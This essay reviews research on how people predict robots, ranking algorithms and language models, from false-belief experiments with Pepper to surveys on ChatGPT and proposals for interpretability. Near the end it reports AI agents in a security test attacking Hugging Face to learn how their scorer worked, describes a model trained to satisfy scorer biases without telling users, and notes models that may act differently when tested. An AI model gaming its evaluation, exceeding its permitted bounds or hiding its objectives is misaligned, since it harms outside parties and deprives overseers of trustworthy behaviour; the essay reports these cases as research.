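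Brain imaging is better evidence about the process people use to make predictions than about the theory they apply. Even if people's scans were identical when they thought about a robot and about a person, they might still be using different theories, because the same part of the brain could apply both. Scans could also differ when the theory is the same, since people can change how they work out a prediction without changing their theory. The right temporo-parietal junction is also involved in other tasks, such as redirecting attention.

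### Explaining what a robot did

Another approach is to ask people why a machine did something, or what it will do, and count how often they mention mental states. The results conflict. Wykowska reports that when Levin and colleagues gave people scenarios with open endings, the participants attributed intentions to humans much more readily than to a robot or a computer. Marchesi and colleagues likewise found that people preferred mechanical explanations for a robot and mental ones for a human, although mental explanations of the robot were not rare. But de Graaf and Malle found that people explain robots' behaviour much as they explain human behaviour, and treat it as intentional. Thellman and colleagues found the same in an earlier study.

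Wykowska suggests that the studies disagree because they measured different things. The way a question is asked can affect the answer. Suppose a researcher shows people a picture of a robot reaching for a box and asks them to choose between two explanations, that the robot wants the box or that a motor has moved its arm. Both may be good explanations. Someone who chooses the motor has shown that she knows how robots work, but she may still use the robot's goal to predict which box it will reach for next. If the researcher instead asks "Why did the robot reach for the box?", the wording prompts people to say what the robot wanted, as it would if the question were about a person.

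Babies can't be influenced by the wording of a question. Wykowska describes an experiment by Okumura and colleagues in which infants of 10 and 12 months followed a robot's gaze as readily as a person's. But only the 12-month-olds looked for an object before it appeared, and only when a person had looked that way. They seem to have learned that a person's glance usually means there is something to see, but not to have extended this to the robot. This could be the beginning of a separate model for machines, or it could be caution about something unfamiliar, since a one-year-old has watched people look at things thousands of times and has probably never seen a robot do it.

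### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Most of these studies test whether people mention mental states at all. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, also looked at what else people conclude once they have attributed one. They gave each of 513 Americans one version of a story about Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser on a farm and pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". In half the versions, he knows about the pollution. Then either the season is dry and many people fall ill, or rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does.

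Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong Jarvis's action was, how much blame he deserved, and how strongly they agreed that he knew he would pollute the water and that he wanted to. Whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot made no significant overall difference to the ratings of knowledge or desire. It had a small effect on blame, accounting for about 4% of the variation after allowing for the other factors in the experiment, while whether Jarvis knew accounted for about 22%.

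The knowledge ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the story told participants whether Jarvis knew, and those who agreed that the robot knew may only have been repeating what they had read. The desire ratings are more informative, because the story never mentioned what Jarvis wanted. Participants generally did not think he wanted to pollute the water, but they were more inclined to think so if he knew that he would. Stuart and Kneer found no sign that this effect was weaker for the robot than for the man.

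A difference in kind would have to show up in links such as this one, and here people seem to have reasoned about the robot as they reason about each other. But this is only one link, and finding no significant difference does not prove that there is none.

The researchers also checked whether people meant the word "knew" literally. On another screen, participants rated four statements together: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. If people say a robot "knew" something only as a figure of speech, they should have preferred one of the weaker statements for the robot. They didn't prefer the weaker statements for the robot any more than for the man or the company.

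Participants did judge the robot differently when people fell ill, blaming it less than the man or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Humans usually get more blame when things turn out badly, as the man did here when he did not know about the pollution.

Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a human who is really responsible after a disaster, but have no need to when no harm has been done. If so, the ratings reflect who people think should answer for the harm more than what they think goes on in the robot.

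The same thing may have affected the ratings of knowledge. When the robot knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants rated its knowledge lower than the man's, although both stories included the sentence "Jarvis knows this." When it rained and nobody fell ill, the ratings were about the same. The rain came after Jarvis's decision, so it could not have changed what Jarvis knew. Ratings like these can therefore shift for reasons unrelated to how people think a machine works.

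### Whether ChatGPT has experiences

Surveys about chatbots have mostly asked about consciousness. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming found that most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT. Metzgar gives the figure as two thirds. The more often people used ChatGPT, the more experience they attributed to it, though the survey can't show whether using it changed their minds or whether people who already saw it that way were more inclined to use it.

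Another survey from the same period seems to show the opposite. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers surveyed in May 2024. The median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the means to 16% and 12%.

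The two surveys can both be right because they asked different questions. Someone who thinks ChatGPT probably feels nothing, but isn't sure, might choose a point just above zero when asked how much experience it has, and say 5% when asked for the probability that it has any. She would count as attributing some experience to ChatGPT in the first survey but as a sceptic in the second.

We can't learn from either question how she predicts what ChatGPT will do. But Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI systems would need subjective experience to match humans at various tasks. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most of the researchers did not think so for any of the tasks.

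This is a disagreement about how machines work, and it leads to different predictions. A person who believes that only something with feelings can be a good therapist, and that chatbots have none, will expect a chatbot to fail in ways that a researcher would not expect. People may therefore not share a single theory of machines. The public's answers suggest a theory in which ability depends on experience, as it might seem to in humans, while most of the researchers do not assume that link in machines. By the definition used here, the two groups' theories may differ in kind.

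### Theory of machine

Some psychologists study people's beliefs about algorithms without asking about minds. They call these beliefs a "theory of machine", a phrase that appears in the title of a 2022 chapter by J. M. Logg. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains that the theory covers how an intelligent system works, what information it uses, what it can and cannot do, and how it is likely to behave. It is broader than a theory of machine mind, since a person can believe that a program uses only her age and income without thinking it has beliefs.

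Much of this research compares people's trust in algorithms with their trust in other people. A well-known finding is that people avoid an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake. For example, someone might give up on a navigation app after one wrong turn but forgive a friend for the same mistake. She may be assuming that the app will make the same error every time, while her friend was only distracted. If so, she could be using the same variable for both, how likely an error is to repeat, and giving it a higher value for the app.

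Conversation also affects how much people rely on a machine's advice. In-Mind describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter in which people estimated quantities and then saw advice that ChatGPT had produced beforehand. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and some could ask for one. Researchers usually measure reliance on advice by how far people move towards it. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the advice 200 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. On average, participants gave the advice more weight than their own first guess. They gave it more when they had an explanation or could ask for one, but less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor.

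People evidently pay attention to the reasons a chatbot gives, as they would with a human adviser. The experiment doesn't show what they believe about how the chatbot works. A person may follow its advice because she thinks it has read a great deal, because she thinks computers are good with numbers, or because she has no idea what the answer is.

Rebholz has since proposed a revision, which In-Mind calls "Theory of Machine 2.0". It compares AI systems with one another as well as with people. Some systems search for outside information and some ask follow-up questions, so users may come to expect different things of each. If they do, asking what people think of "AI" is a bit like asking what they think of "people". A user who has learned that one chatbot checks the news and another does not may be treating them as she would treat two colleagues, only one of whom reads the papers. She could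 do this with her existing theory of human mind, but she would need a new theory if the systems had peculiarities that people don't have. Research on trust and reliance does not show which peculiarities users have noticed.

### The same words for different beliefs

People can give the same answer about a robot on a questionnaire while disagreeing about whether it has a mind. Suppose a robot is looking at an apple, and four people say "It thinks this is an apple." One of them means it literally. An engineer means that the robot's object detector has output "apple", and she doesn't think the robot has beliefs. A father playing with his daughter means that the robot thinks so in the story they are making up. The fourth person has no opinion about robots' minds and assumes the belief only to predict what the robot will do.

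If attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it, then only the first of the four people has attributed one, and the others have said something that sounds the same. On this view, researchers cannot study what people attribute to robots without also considering what they take to be real, and counting the mental words people use will overestimate how many of them apply their theory of human minds to machines. The alternative view, that all four attribute the same belief and differ only over whether it is real, fits the distinction Thellman and Ziemke draw between the mental states people ascribe to robots and whether they think that robots have minds.

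For many purposes the disagreement makes no difference. If someone asks the robot to put the object away, all four may expect it to go to the fruit bowl. But the engineer's reason for saying "It thinks this is an apple" can lead her to a different prediction from the others. If she knows that the detector can output only "apple" or "banana", she will expect the robot to call a pear one or the other. The person who meant the words literally may expect it to hesitate or say that it doesn't know. A researcher could detect their different theories by showing them a pear and asking each of them what the robot will call it.

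## How accurately people predict what machines do

One way to test prediction is to show people a pear and ask what the robot will call it. Researchers have run similar tests with robots, trivia-answering programs, social media feeds and language models. The pattern of people's errors matters more than the number in deciding whether their theories of machine and human minds differ in degree or in kind. Errors caused by a wrong value should shrink quickly once people have seen what the machine does, while errors caused by a missing variable should persist.

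A success rate also needs a comparison. If people predict a robot's actions correctly 60% of the time, the robot may be hard to predict, or the task may be so hard that they would do no better with a person. To find out which, researchers have to test how well the same people predict other humans on the same task, and only some of the experiments include this test.

### What a robot has seen or heard

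People can tell whether Maxi saw his mother move the chocolate because they know roughly what human eyes can do. They usually cannot tell by looking at a robot what it has seen or heard, so they do not know which beliefs to attribute to it. Thellman and Ziemke (2020) named this the perceptual belief problem in *Do You See what I See?* and ran four experiments on it with 155 people.

Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two baskets in front of it. An experimenter put a ball in one basket and asked Pepper where it was, and Pepper pointed. Then the experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot, silently moved the ball to the other basket, and asked again. An eye tracker recorded whether participants looked at one of Pepper's arms before it moved. If they looked at the arm nearer the old basket, they presumably expected Pepper not to know that the ball had moved.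 Pepper could not see anything in these videos, so a "correct" prediction is one that matches the abilities the researchers chose to give it.

In the first experiment, 30 people saw a blackout curtain and 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. Most of them didn't look at either arm in time. In the blackout group, 13 did, and 11 of those looked towards the old basket, which would have been the right prediction for a person behind the curtain. In the transparent group, four looked towards the old basket and six towards the new one. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people were unsure whether Pepper could see through the clear plastic, but ten looks are too few to tell uncertainty from a moderate preference for one basket.

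The second experiment tested hearing. The curtain was opaque again, but the containers now made distinctive sounds, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone. All eight recorded looks went to the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke take this as evidence that people assumed Pepper could recognise the sounds. However, they report that the looks went to the left arm, which by their own description of the set-up would mean people assumed Pepper could not. Either the label or the conclusion must be a mistake, so the result is hard to use.

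In the third experiment, participants from the first watched several more rounds. Pepper always located the ball behind the blackout curtain and never behind the transparent one, the opposite of what a person would do. On the first trial, 26% of participants' recorded looks were correct. This rose to 64% after they had seen Pepper respond once, then was 73%, 75% and 69% over the next three trials.

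The 26% success rate is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so participants had a definite but wrong expectation that Pepper's senses were like their own. Most of them corrected it after a single observation, as one would expect if they only had to change a value, like the observer who learns that a robot's sensor works through screens. But the ball changed sides on every trial, so the correct arm alternated too, and participants could have learned that pattern without thinking about what Pepper saw. Testing whether the new value carried over, for instance to a closed box, would have settled which explanation was right.

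The fourth experiment instead gave people verbal information about the robot. Before each of three trials, 32 participants read a statement, for example that the robot could see through structures that people cannot, while another 33 read nothing. The informed group made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%) and the other group made 16 out of 36 (44%). The difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might not help much.

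Watching the robot clearly helped, raising correct predictions from about a quarter to about 70%. The evidence that telling people doesn't help is weak, because the experiment had only 74 looks in total and could easily have missed a real improvement of 19 percentage points. In the trial with the blackout curtain, telling people improved predictions by 42 points, a significant gain and about as large as the gain from watching.

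### What people expect an AI to know

A robot's senses are one kind of value that people can get wrong, and its abilities are another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, studied what people expect an AI to know, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method places the ability of whoever is answering and the difficulty of the questions on a single scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

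P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

where *a* is the ability and *d* the difficulty. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, or about 6 right answers out of 12. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. One score cannot reveal both numbers, because 9 out of 12 might come from an able person on hard questions or a weaker one on easy questions. But when many people answer the same sets of questions, researchers can estimate both.

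Kelly and colleagues applied this both to scores and to people's guesses about them. If someone guesses that an AI got 11 out of 12 on one set and 8 on another, her guesses show how able she thinks the AI is and how hard she thinks each set was for it.

In January 2023, 203 American online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic was similar to that of the human partners, so any difference in what people expected could not be due to the partners' real accuracy. Two thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each set, and the rest never did.

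Participants who received no feedback thought, on average, that the AI had scored 3.0 points more than they had and that another person had scored 0.8 points more. Feedback changed people's estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. For the less accurate partners, the difference was about 0.2 points.

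The human comparison also shows that people make some of the same errors about humans as about AI. The less accurate partners scored about three points below the average participant. Even after 16 rounds of feedback, participants rated these partners about as accurate as themselves, whether the partner was a person or an AI. Without the human partners, this error would have looked like a failure to understand AI.

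The mistakes specific to AI look like wrong values for variables the observer already uses. Participants distinguished between topics, since a model that allowed the partner a separate ability in each topic predicted their guesses better than one with a single ability. But they expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they did with a person. The actual scores were about equally correlated across topics for AIs and people. An observer can correct this mistake without adding a variable, by lowering the correlation she expects between an AI's abilities.

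Kelly and colleagues also compared three ideas about how people arrive at these estimates:

- they assume that the partner is just like themselves;
- they start from their own ability and add or subtract something for each topic, while assuming that the same questions are hard for both;
- they estimate the partner's abilities and difficulties independently of their own.

The researchers measured how well each idea predicted the participants' next round of guesses, using a score in nats where lower is better. Picking one of the 13 possible answers at random gives 2.56. For human partners, the second idea did best, with 2.00 against 2.13 for the third. For AI partners, the third did best, but only narrowly, with 2.13 against 2.18 for the next best. The first idea did worse than chance for both kinds of partner.

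Without feedback, participants who thought they had done badly on a set also lowered their estimate for a human partner, but hardly changed it for an AI. People therefore seem to use themselves as a starting point for judging another person more than for judging an AI. They fill in the values differently, but the variables are still abilities and difficulties, so the theory has not changed in kind.

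The study had one task and no expert users, and its AI systems were much weaker than current ones. A participant who gave today's best models three extra points might well be right. The expectation that an AI is equally good at everything is less likely to have become accurate, because a model can improve greatly overall and still be better at some tasks than others.

### Which algorithms people can predict

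Many algorithms follow a rule that the user has to work out. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be *available*, meaning that the concept behind its behaviour comes readily to mind. It must be *compact*, meaning that its behaviour amounts to one concept, or to several that people already treat as one, such as likes, views and reposts, which they think of as "engagement". It must also be *aligned*, meaning that a person who applies the concept would get the same results as the algorithm.

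The researchers tested this on 1,250 Americans and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, without an explanation of how it worked. Participants then practised predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback, and finally made predictions about new pairs without feedback. Random guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

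Participants were right 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% for the other twenty. They were right 79.6% of the time for the hardest of the five and 61.6% for the easiest of the twenty. Internal complexity did not make an algorithm hard to predict. Participants did well with one that used GPT-4o to rate the quality of the writing, but badly with one that counted first-person pronouns, because hardly anyone thought of pronouns.

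The three ways of failing have different causes. Most participants seem to have looked for a rule of the form "posts with more of some feature rank higher". An algorithm that favours commas fits this form, but few people would think of commas, so the participant starts by giving the right answer a very low probability. Another algorithm favoured either good or bad writing, depending on whether the post had more than the median number of likes. No single feature fits that rule, so the participant's theory must also include how likes change the effect of quality. When the researchers added random noise to an algorithm's rankings, some errors were bound to remain whatever theory the participant used.

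The alignment condition is partly true by definition, because someone who finds the algorithm's concept and applies it with the same results will predict the algorithm well. The availability and compactness conditions are more informative because they concern whether people will find the concept. Participants whose description of the algorithm was completely right predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, while those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%. So participants rarely had trouble applying a correct theory, but most never found one. When the algorithm did not use engagement, 44% still believed that it did, probably because they had heard that feeds usually do.

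Some participants predicted well with the wrong theory. Two who had been given the pronoun algorithm scored almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old. This rule happened to work for the posts in the experiment, but there is no reason to expect it to work on others. Accurate predictions on one set of cases are therefore not enough to show that someone has understood a machine.

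Popowski and colleagues did not test how well people predict a human's ranking of posts. A magazine editor who secretly preferred posts with more commas would presumably puzzle readers as much as the algorithm did. If so, the low score for that algorithm reflects its unusual rule more than the fact that a machine followed it. But human editors seldom follow such rules, whereas programmers can give an algorithm any rule.

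### From one answer to the next

A user who has seen a chatbot answer one question has to judge which others it can answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make this judgement the human generalization function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

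For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, their reasons were often easy to follow. One participant wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". The patterns were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn to predict when people would change their minds. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one (46% of the time versus 32%). A wrong answer to an easy question also makes people doubt that the model they are judging can answer a hard one, while a right answer has little effect.

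When people misjudge what a model can do, a more capable model can give them worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If a user recognises the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, it will get everything right. If she concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it will get a third of the answers wrong.

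The researchers then compared BERT's predictions of people's expectations with the answers of eight models. For a user who relied on a model whenever she thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 fitted them worst, scoring 0.379 against the best model's 0.392.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident, but the difference between the models is very small. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted the model on the questions it gets wrong. Judging from the scores, people would have given every model, large or small, roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions. These figures are also estimates from BERT, and the survey did not tell people which model they were judging, so they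 could not form expectations about GPT-4 in particular.

A lucky guess by the model could explain one of the errors in the study. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked three people as they swapped positions on a football team, then failed an almost identical puzzle with different positions. A person who could solve the first would nearly always solve the second, so the error could suggest that machines require a new kind of theory. But a model that can solve neither puzzle will still guess the right one of three positions a third of the time. If the model guessed here, people overestimated its ability because of one lucky answer, and more examples would have corrected them.

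Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked whether models fail on the questions people find difficult. They tested 32 models from three families, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as rearranging a list. With the help of human participants, they gave each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored about 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter word about 97.

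Models got more answers wrong as questions became harder for people, so human difficulty helps predict their errors. But with few exceptions, they also made mistakes on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Users who expect a model to get easy questions right because it got hard ones right will therefore sometimes be wrong. The newer models also declined fewer questions than the early ones and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible.

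Whether a user needs a new variable to predict these mistakes on easy questions depends on what causes them. Suppose a model gets one easy addition in ten wrong. If its errors are random, the best she can do is predict a 90% chance of success on each question, for an average loss of about 0.33 nats under the scoring rule used for the parcel agent. She only has to assume a higher error rate for the model than for a person. But if all the errors come from one way of wording the question, she needs a variable for the wording.

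Zhou and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. They asked the models each question in 15 wordings. The larger, more trained models were less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. They describe a user whose model fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when she types "3913 + 92 =". If a model did this consistently, it would be a real counterpart of the agent that responds differently to "fetch" and "get". Such failures may also be partly random, since many chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt.

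The error rates in both studies come from models that are now out of date. In a follow-up note, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in slightly later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes do not show how common the failures were. Both studies also cover only single answers. Someone who can predict each step of an agent's 20-step task with 95% accuracy will predict the whole sequence correctly only about 36% of the time, if her errors are independent. The final result may be easier to predict if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

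### How well the same people predict other humans

Vafa and colleagues included a small comparison with humans in an appendix. Fifteen people and several language models answered questions in high-school chemistry and logic. Other participants saw one answer and judged whether whoever gave it would get another question right. They knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which.

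Across 585 pairs of questions, participants' judgements fitted the humans' performance better than the language models'. When participants were confident that an answer would be right or that it would be wrong, they were correct more often if a human had given the answer. Their confidence was less clearly related to how well the language models did.

Participants did not know whether a human or a model had answered, so they must have applied the same theory to both. The difference in accuracy therefore came from differences between the humans and the models, not from participants' beliefs about AI. This is fairly direct evidence that an unadjusted theory of what people know fits language models less well than it fits people. It can't show whether adjusting the theory would be enough, because participants couldn't adjust for a machine without knowing when they were judging one. The sample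 is also small, with only two subjects and 15 people answering.

In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan attributes the result to the models not having humanlike patterns of expertise. He adds that people may get better at predicting language models with use. If the difference is only in which abilities go together, experience should help, because users can learn the new pattern. In the trivia experiment, participants improved over the first few rounds, but after 16 rounds they still underestimated how much the AI's performance varied between topics.

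Thellman and Ziemke did not repeat the test with a person behind the curtain, although they could have. Participants might have predicted a person correctly nearly every time, or the eye tracker might still have recorded some stray looks. We therefore cannot tell how many of the remaining errors about Pepper, roughly 30% after several trials, were due to its being a robot. Thellman and Ziemke cite a large review which found that the results of false-belief tests differ little whether the character is a puppet, a drawing or a real person. This is a reason to expect similar results with other robots, but the puppets in such stories have human senses, unlike Pepper.

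People also make mistakes when they predict what other people will do. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital health coaching, human raters predicted how people described in short scenarios would behave. Their predictions differed noticeably from what real people did, and a language model's predictions were about as good. Some raters said afterwards that they would have needed to know more about the people in the scenarios.

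## How far a separate theory of machine mind would depart from the human one

Nobody has written a complete theory of machine mind, but recent work on language models suggests three ways to build one. An adjusted theory keeps beliefs and desires but corrects the information that goes into them. An extended theory adds variables that seem to have no counterpart in people, such as what a model's training rewarded. A replacement theory predicts a model's behavior from its internal states and might not use beliefs or desires.

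The further a theory departs from the human one, the more its user has to learn or measure before predicting anything. A bigger departure is worthwhile only if it removes errors that a more familiar theory would leave.

### The adjusted theory

To predict Pepper behind its curtain, people only had to find out what the robot could sense. To predict a language model, they may have to correct their assumptions about its everyday background knowledge. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a false-belief story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 could pass the original test, but in the altered version it often still answered as if the character believed the bag held chocolate.

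*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that Pi and colleagues later examined errors of this kind and found that many arose because the models did not infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers said so explicitly. An observer could therefore credit a model with a roughly human grasp of belief but a poor grasp of what transparency implies. She would still have to find out which other everyday implications that model misses, and the next model may miss different ones.

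The adjusted theory works only if a model has something like beliefs and desires that last long enough to guide what it does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) address this by asking whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the representations but leave open whether models have the dispositions.

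Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Li's team then trained probes, small separate networks that predict a fact from a model's internal activity alone. The probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares held a black disc, a white disc or nothing, with an error rate of 1.7%.

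A probe might find information that the model itself never uses. To check, the researchers edited the internal activity so that it encoded a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training. An observer who thought that it had memorised games would have expected it to fail there, while one who credited it with keeping track of the board would have predicted its success. (Later work suggests that it also relies partly on a patchwork of rules of thumb.)

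Dispositions to act are harder to establish. On the account that Goldstein and Levinstein use, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A coding agent seems to meet this description when it divides a task into parts, writes the code, runs tests and changes its plan after a failure. But they give several reasons for doubt:

- the agent's goal comes from the user's instructions;
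- each session usually starts with no memory of the last;
- training, hidden instructions and the user's requests all influence behaviour, with no clear order of priority among them;
- a slight change in the wording of a prompt can change the behaviour a great deal.

An agent's reliance on instructions for its goal and its lack of lasting memory are reasons to doubt that it has a mind like ours, but they hardly make it less predictable. Someone who has read the instructions may know the agent's goal better than she knows a colleague's, and if the agent has no memory of yesterday, nothing that happened then can make it act in a way she doesn't expect. Competing influences and sensitivity to wording are bigger problems for prediction, and Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires.

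They suggest two replies. One, discussed earlier, is to treat each session as a new agent. The other is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe in order to achieve it. The second reply can be tested. A model that wants to please should give two users with opposite opinions the answers each would like, but it should treat "fetch the parcel" and "get the parcel" alike, because the user wants the same thing. If it responds differently to the two requests, a desire to please cannot explain the difference.

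The adjusted theory is the easiest of the three to use, since anyone who can read the conversation can apply it. It also predicts behaviour well in new situations. If a coding agent cannot find the file it needs, an observer who knows its goal can predict that it will search for the file or write a replacement, even if nobody has tested that agent with a missing file.

### The extended theory

An extended theory would keep beliefs and desires but add whatever else makes a systematic difference to a model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list four things that researchers should vary when they test a language model:

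- its parameters and the standing instructions its provider gives it;
- the user's prompt, including its type, its wording and the order of its parts;
- the tools it can use, such as a search engine or email;
- the context window, which is the text of the conversation that the model can currently draw on.

The list is meant as a plan for experiments, but a predictor could also treat each item as a variable. Some of the items have fairly close human counterparts. A person also does more when she has more tools, and a clerk follows an employer's instructions that the customer never sees. If the start of a long conversation has dropped out of the context window, an observer can predict the result by supposing that the model never received it. None of these requires a difference in kind. The order and wording of a prompt are stronger candidates for one when they change what the model does without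 changing what it has learned from the prompt.

Training incentives are another candidate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a model that researchers trained to believe that the systems scoring its answers had fixed biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy these biases without telling the user. When asked for a banana bread recipe, the model was inclined to add chocolate. An observer who knew about the training could have predicted this, but not one who considered only what the user wanted.

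Once she knows about the training, though, she can describe the model as wanting a good score and believing that chocolate will earn one. Knowing the incentive helps her identify the right belief and desire, and she can then use the human theory to make the prediction. The theory would need a separate variable for training only if training affected behaviour in ways that no stable belief or desire could capture. She also cannot rely on the incentive alone. Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers regularly fail to predict what language models will do from their training objective, data and architecture.

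In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

Someone who had known this motive beforehand could have predicted that the agents would look for information about the scorer, but not that they would attack, because there are many harmless ways to learn how a test is marked. Predicting the attack would also have required knowing what the agents believed they would find at Hugging Face and how little weight they gave to staying within the test. If the motive is correct, agents who receive a full description of the scorer at the start of the next test should have much less reason to look for one.

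### Why internal states need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede think that looking inside a model for its beliefs and desires is too fragile a method on its own, though it might seem easier than testing the model's behaviour under so many conditions. Researchers who use this method choose a candidate internal state and check whether it has the features of a belief, such as being usually accurate, fitting with other such states, appearing across different subjects, and influencing what the model does. But states of other kinds can have the same features.

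Acceptance means treating something as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. Throughout a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and everything she says in court will fit with his innocence. To find out whether she also believes it, someone would have to see what she does when the stakes or the evidence change. Likewise, a model might write code on the assumption that a user's database is secure, then list its weaknesses when asked for a security review. A probe that distinguishes true sentences from false ones was not designed to tell whether the model believed the database was secure or only accepted it.

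A probe can also reflect the researchers' concepts instead of the model's. If experts accept every true sentence in the training set and reject every false one, a probe may have learned to detect what experts believe rather than what is true. Researchers probing Othello-GPT got very different results when they labelled the squares by colour than when they labelled them by whose turn it was. Some of these problems can be fixed. The early truth detectors failed on negated sentences, but later ones separate a general truth direction from one that depends on whether the sentence is negated, and the general direction also works on new topics.

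Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Biologists first studied how the fish respond to signals applied to their whole bodies. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals were mostly communication between fish and that prey produced much narrower ones. Observing this behaviour led them to try narrow signals, and they discovered an internal filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

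Testing behaviour across conditions takes many runs. If each of the four things on Friedman and Duede's list had only five settings, there would be 625 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), and 100 trials of each would take 62,500 runs. Researchers would have to repeat at least some of these runs for every new model. Most users cannot see a model's standing instructions or its training, so they could apply the theory only if someone else published the results.

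Behavioural tests can also mislead if a model acts differently when it detects a test, a possibility that Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Internal evidence would be most useful in that case.

### The replacement theory

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using internal evidence to find out what a system believes and wants. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 0.5. Propositional interpretability means explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of these attitudes.

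His long-term aim is a "thought log", an automatic record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. A chess program's log might record that it has the goal of winning, that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and that it therefore adopts the goal of moving the queen there. The log has to record whole propositions because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". It also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition, since a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

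Chalmers's proposal changes a predictor's evidence much more than her theory. She would read beliefs and goals from the system's internal states and predict that the system will do what it believes will achieve its goals. Chalmers expects AI systems to follow some version of that principle, because he thinks it is part of what believing and desiring are. He allows that other principles of human psychology may not hold for them, and that we may need more general attitudes than belief and desire, including ones whose contents are more like maps than sentences.

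He also concedes that an explanation based on a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than one based on attitudes. He defends explanations based on attitudes because people can understand them, and because they supply reasons and generalisations that a description of the algorithm might miss. So if prediction were all that mattered, and people could follow the algorithm, a replacement theory might well be better.

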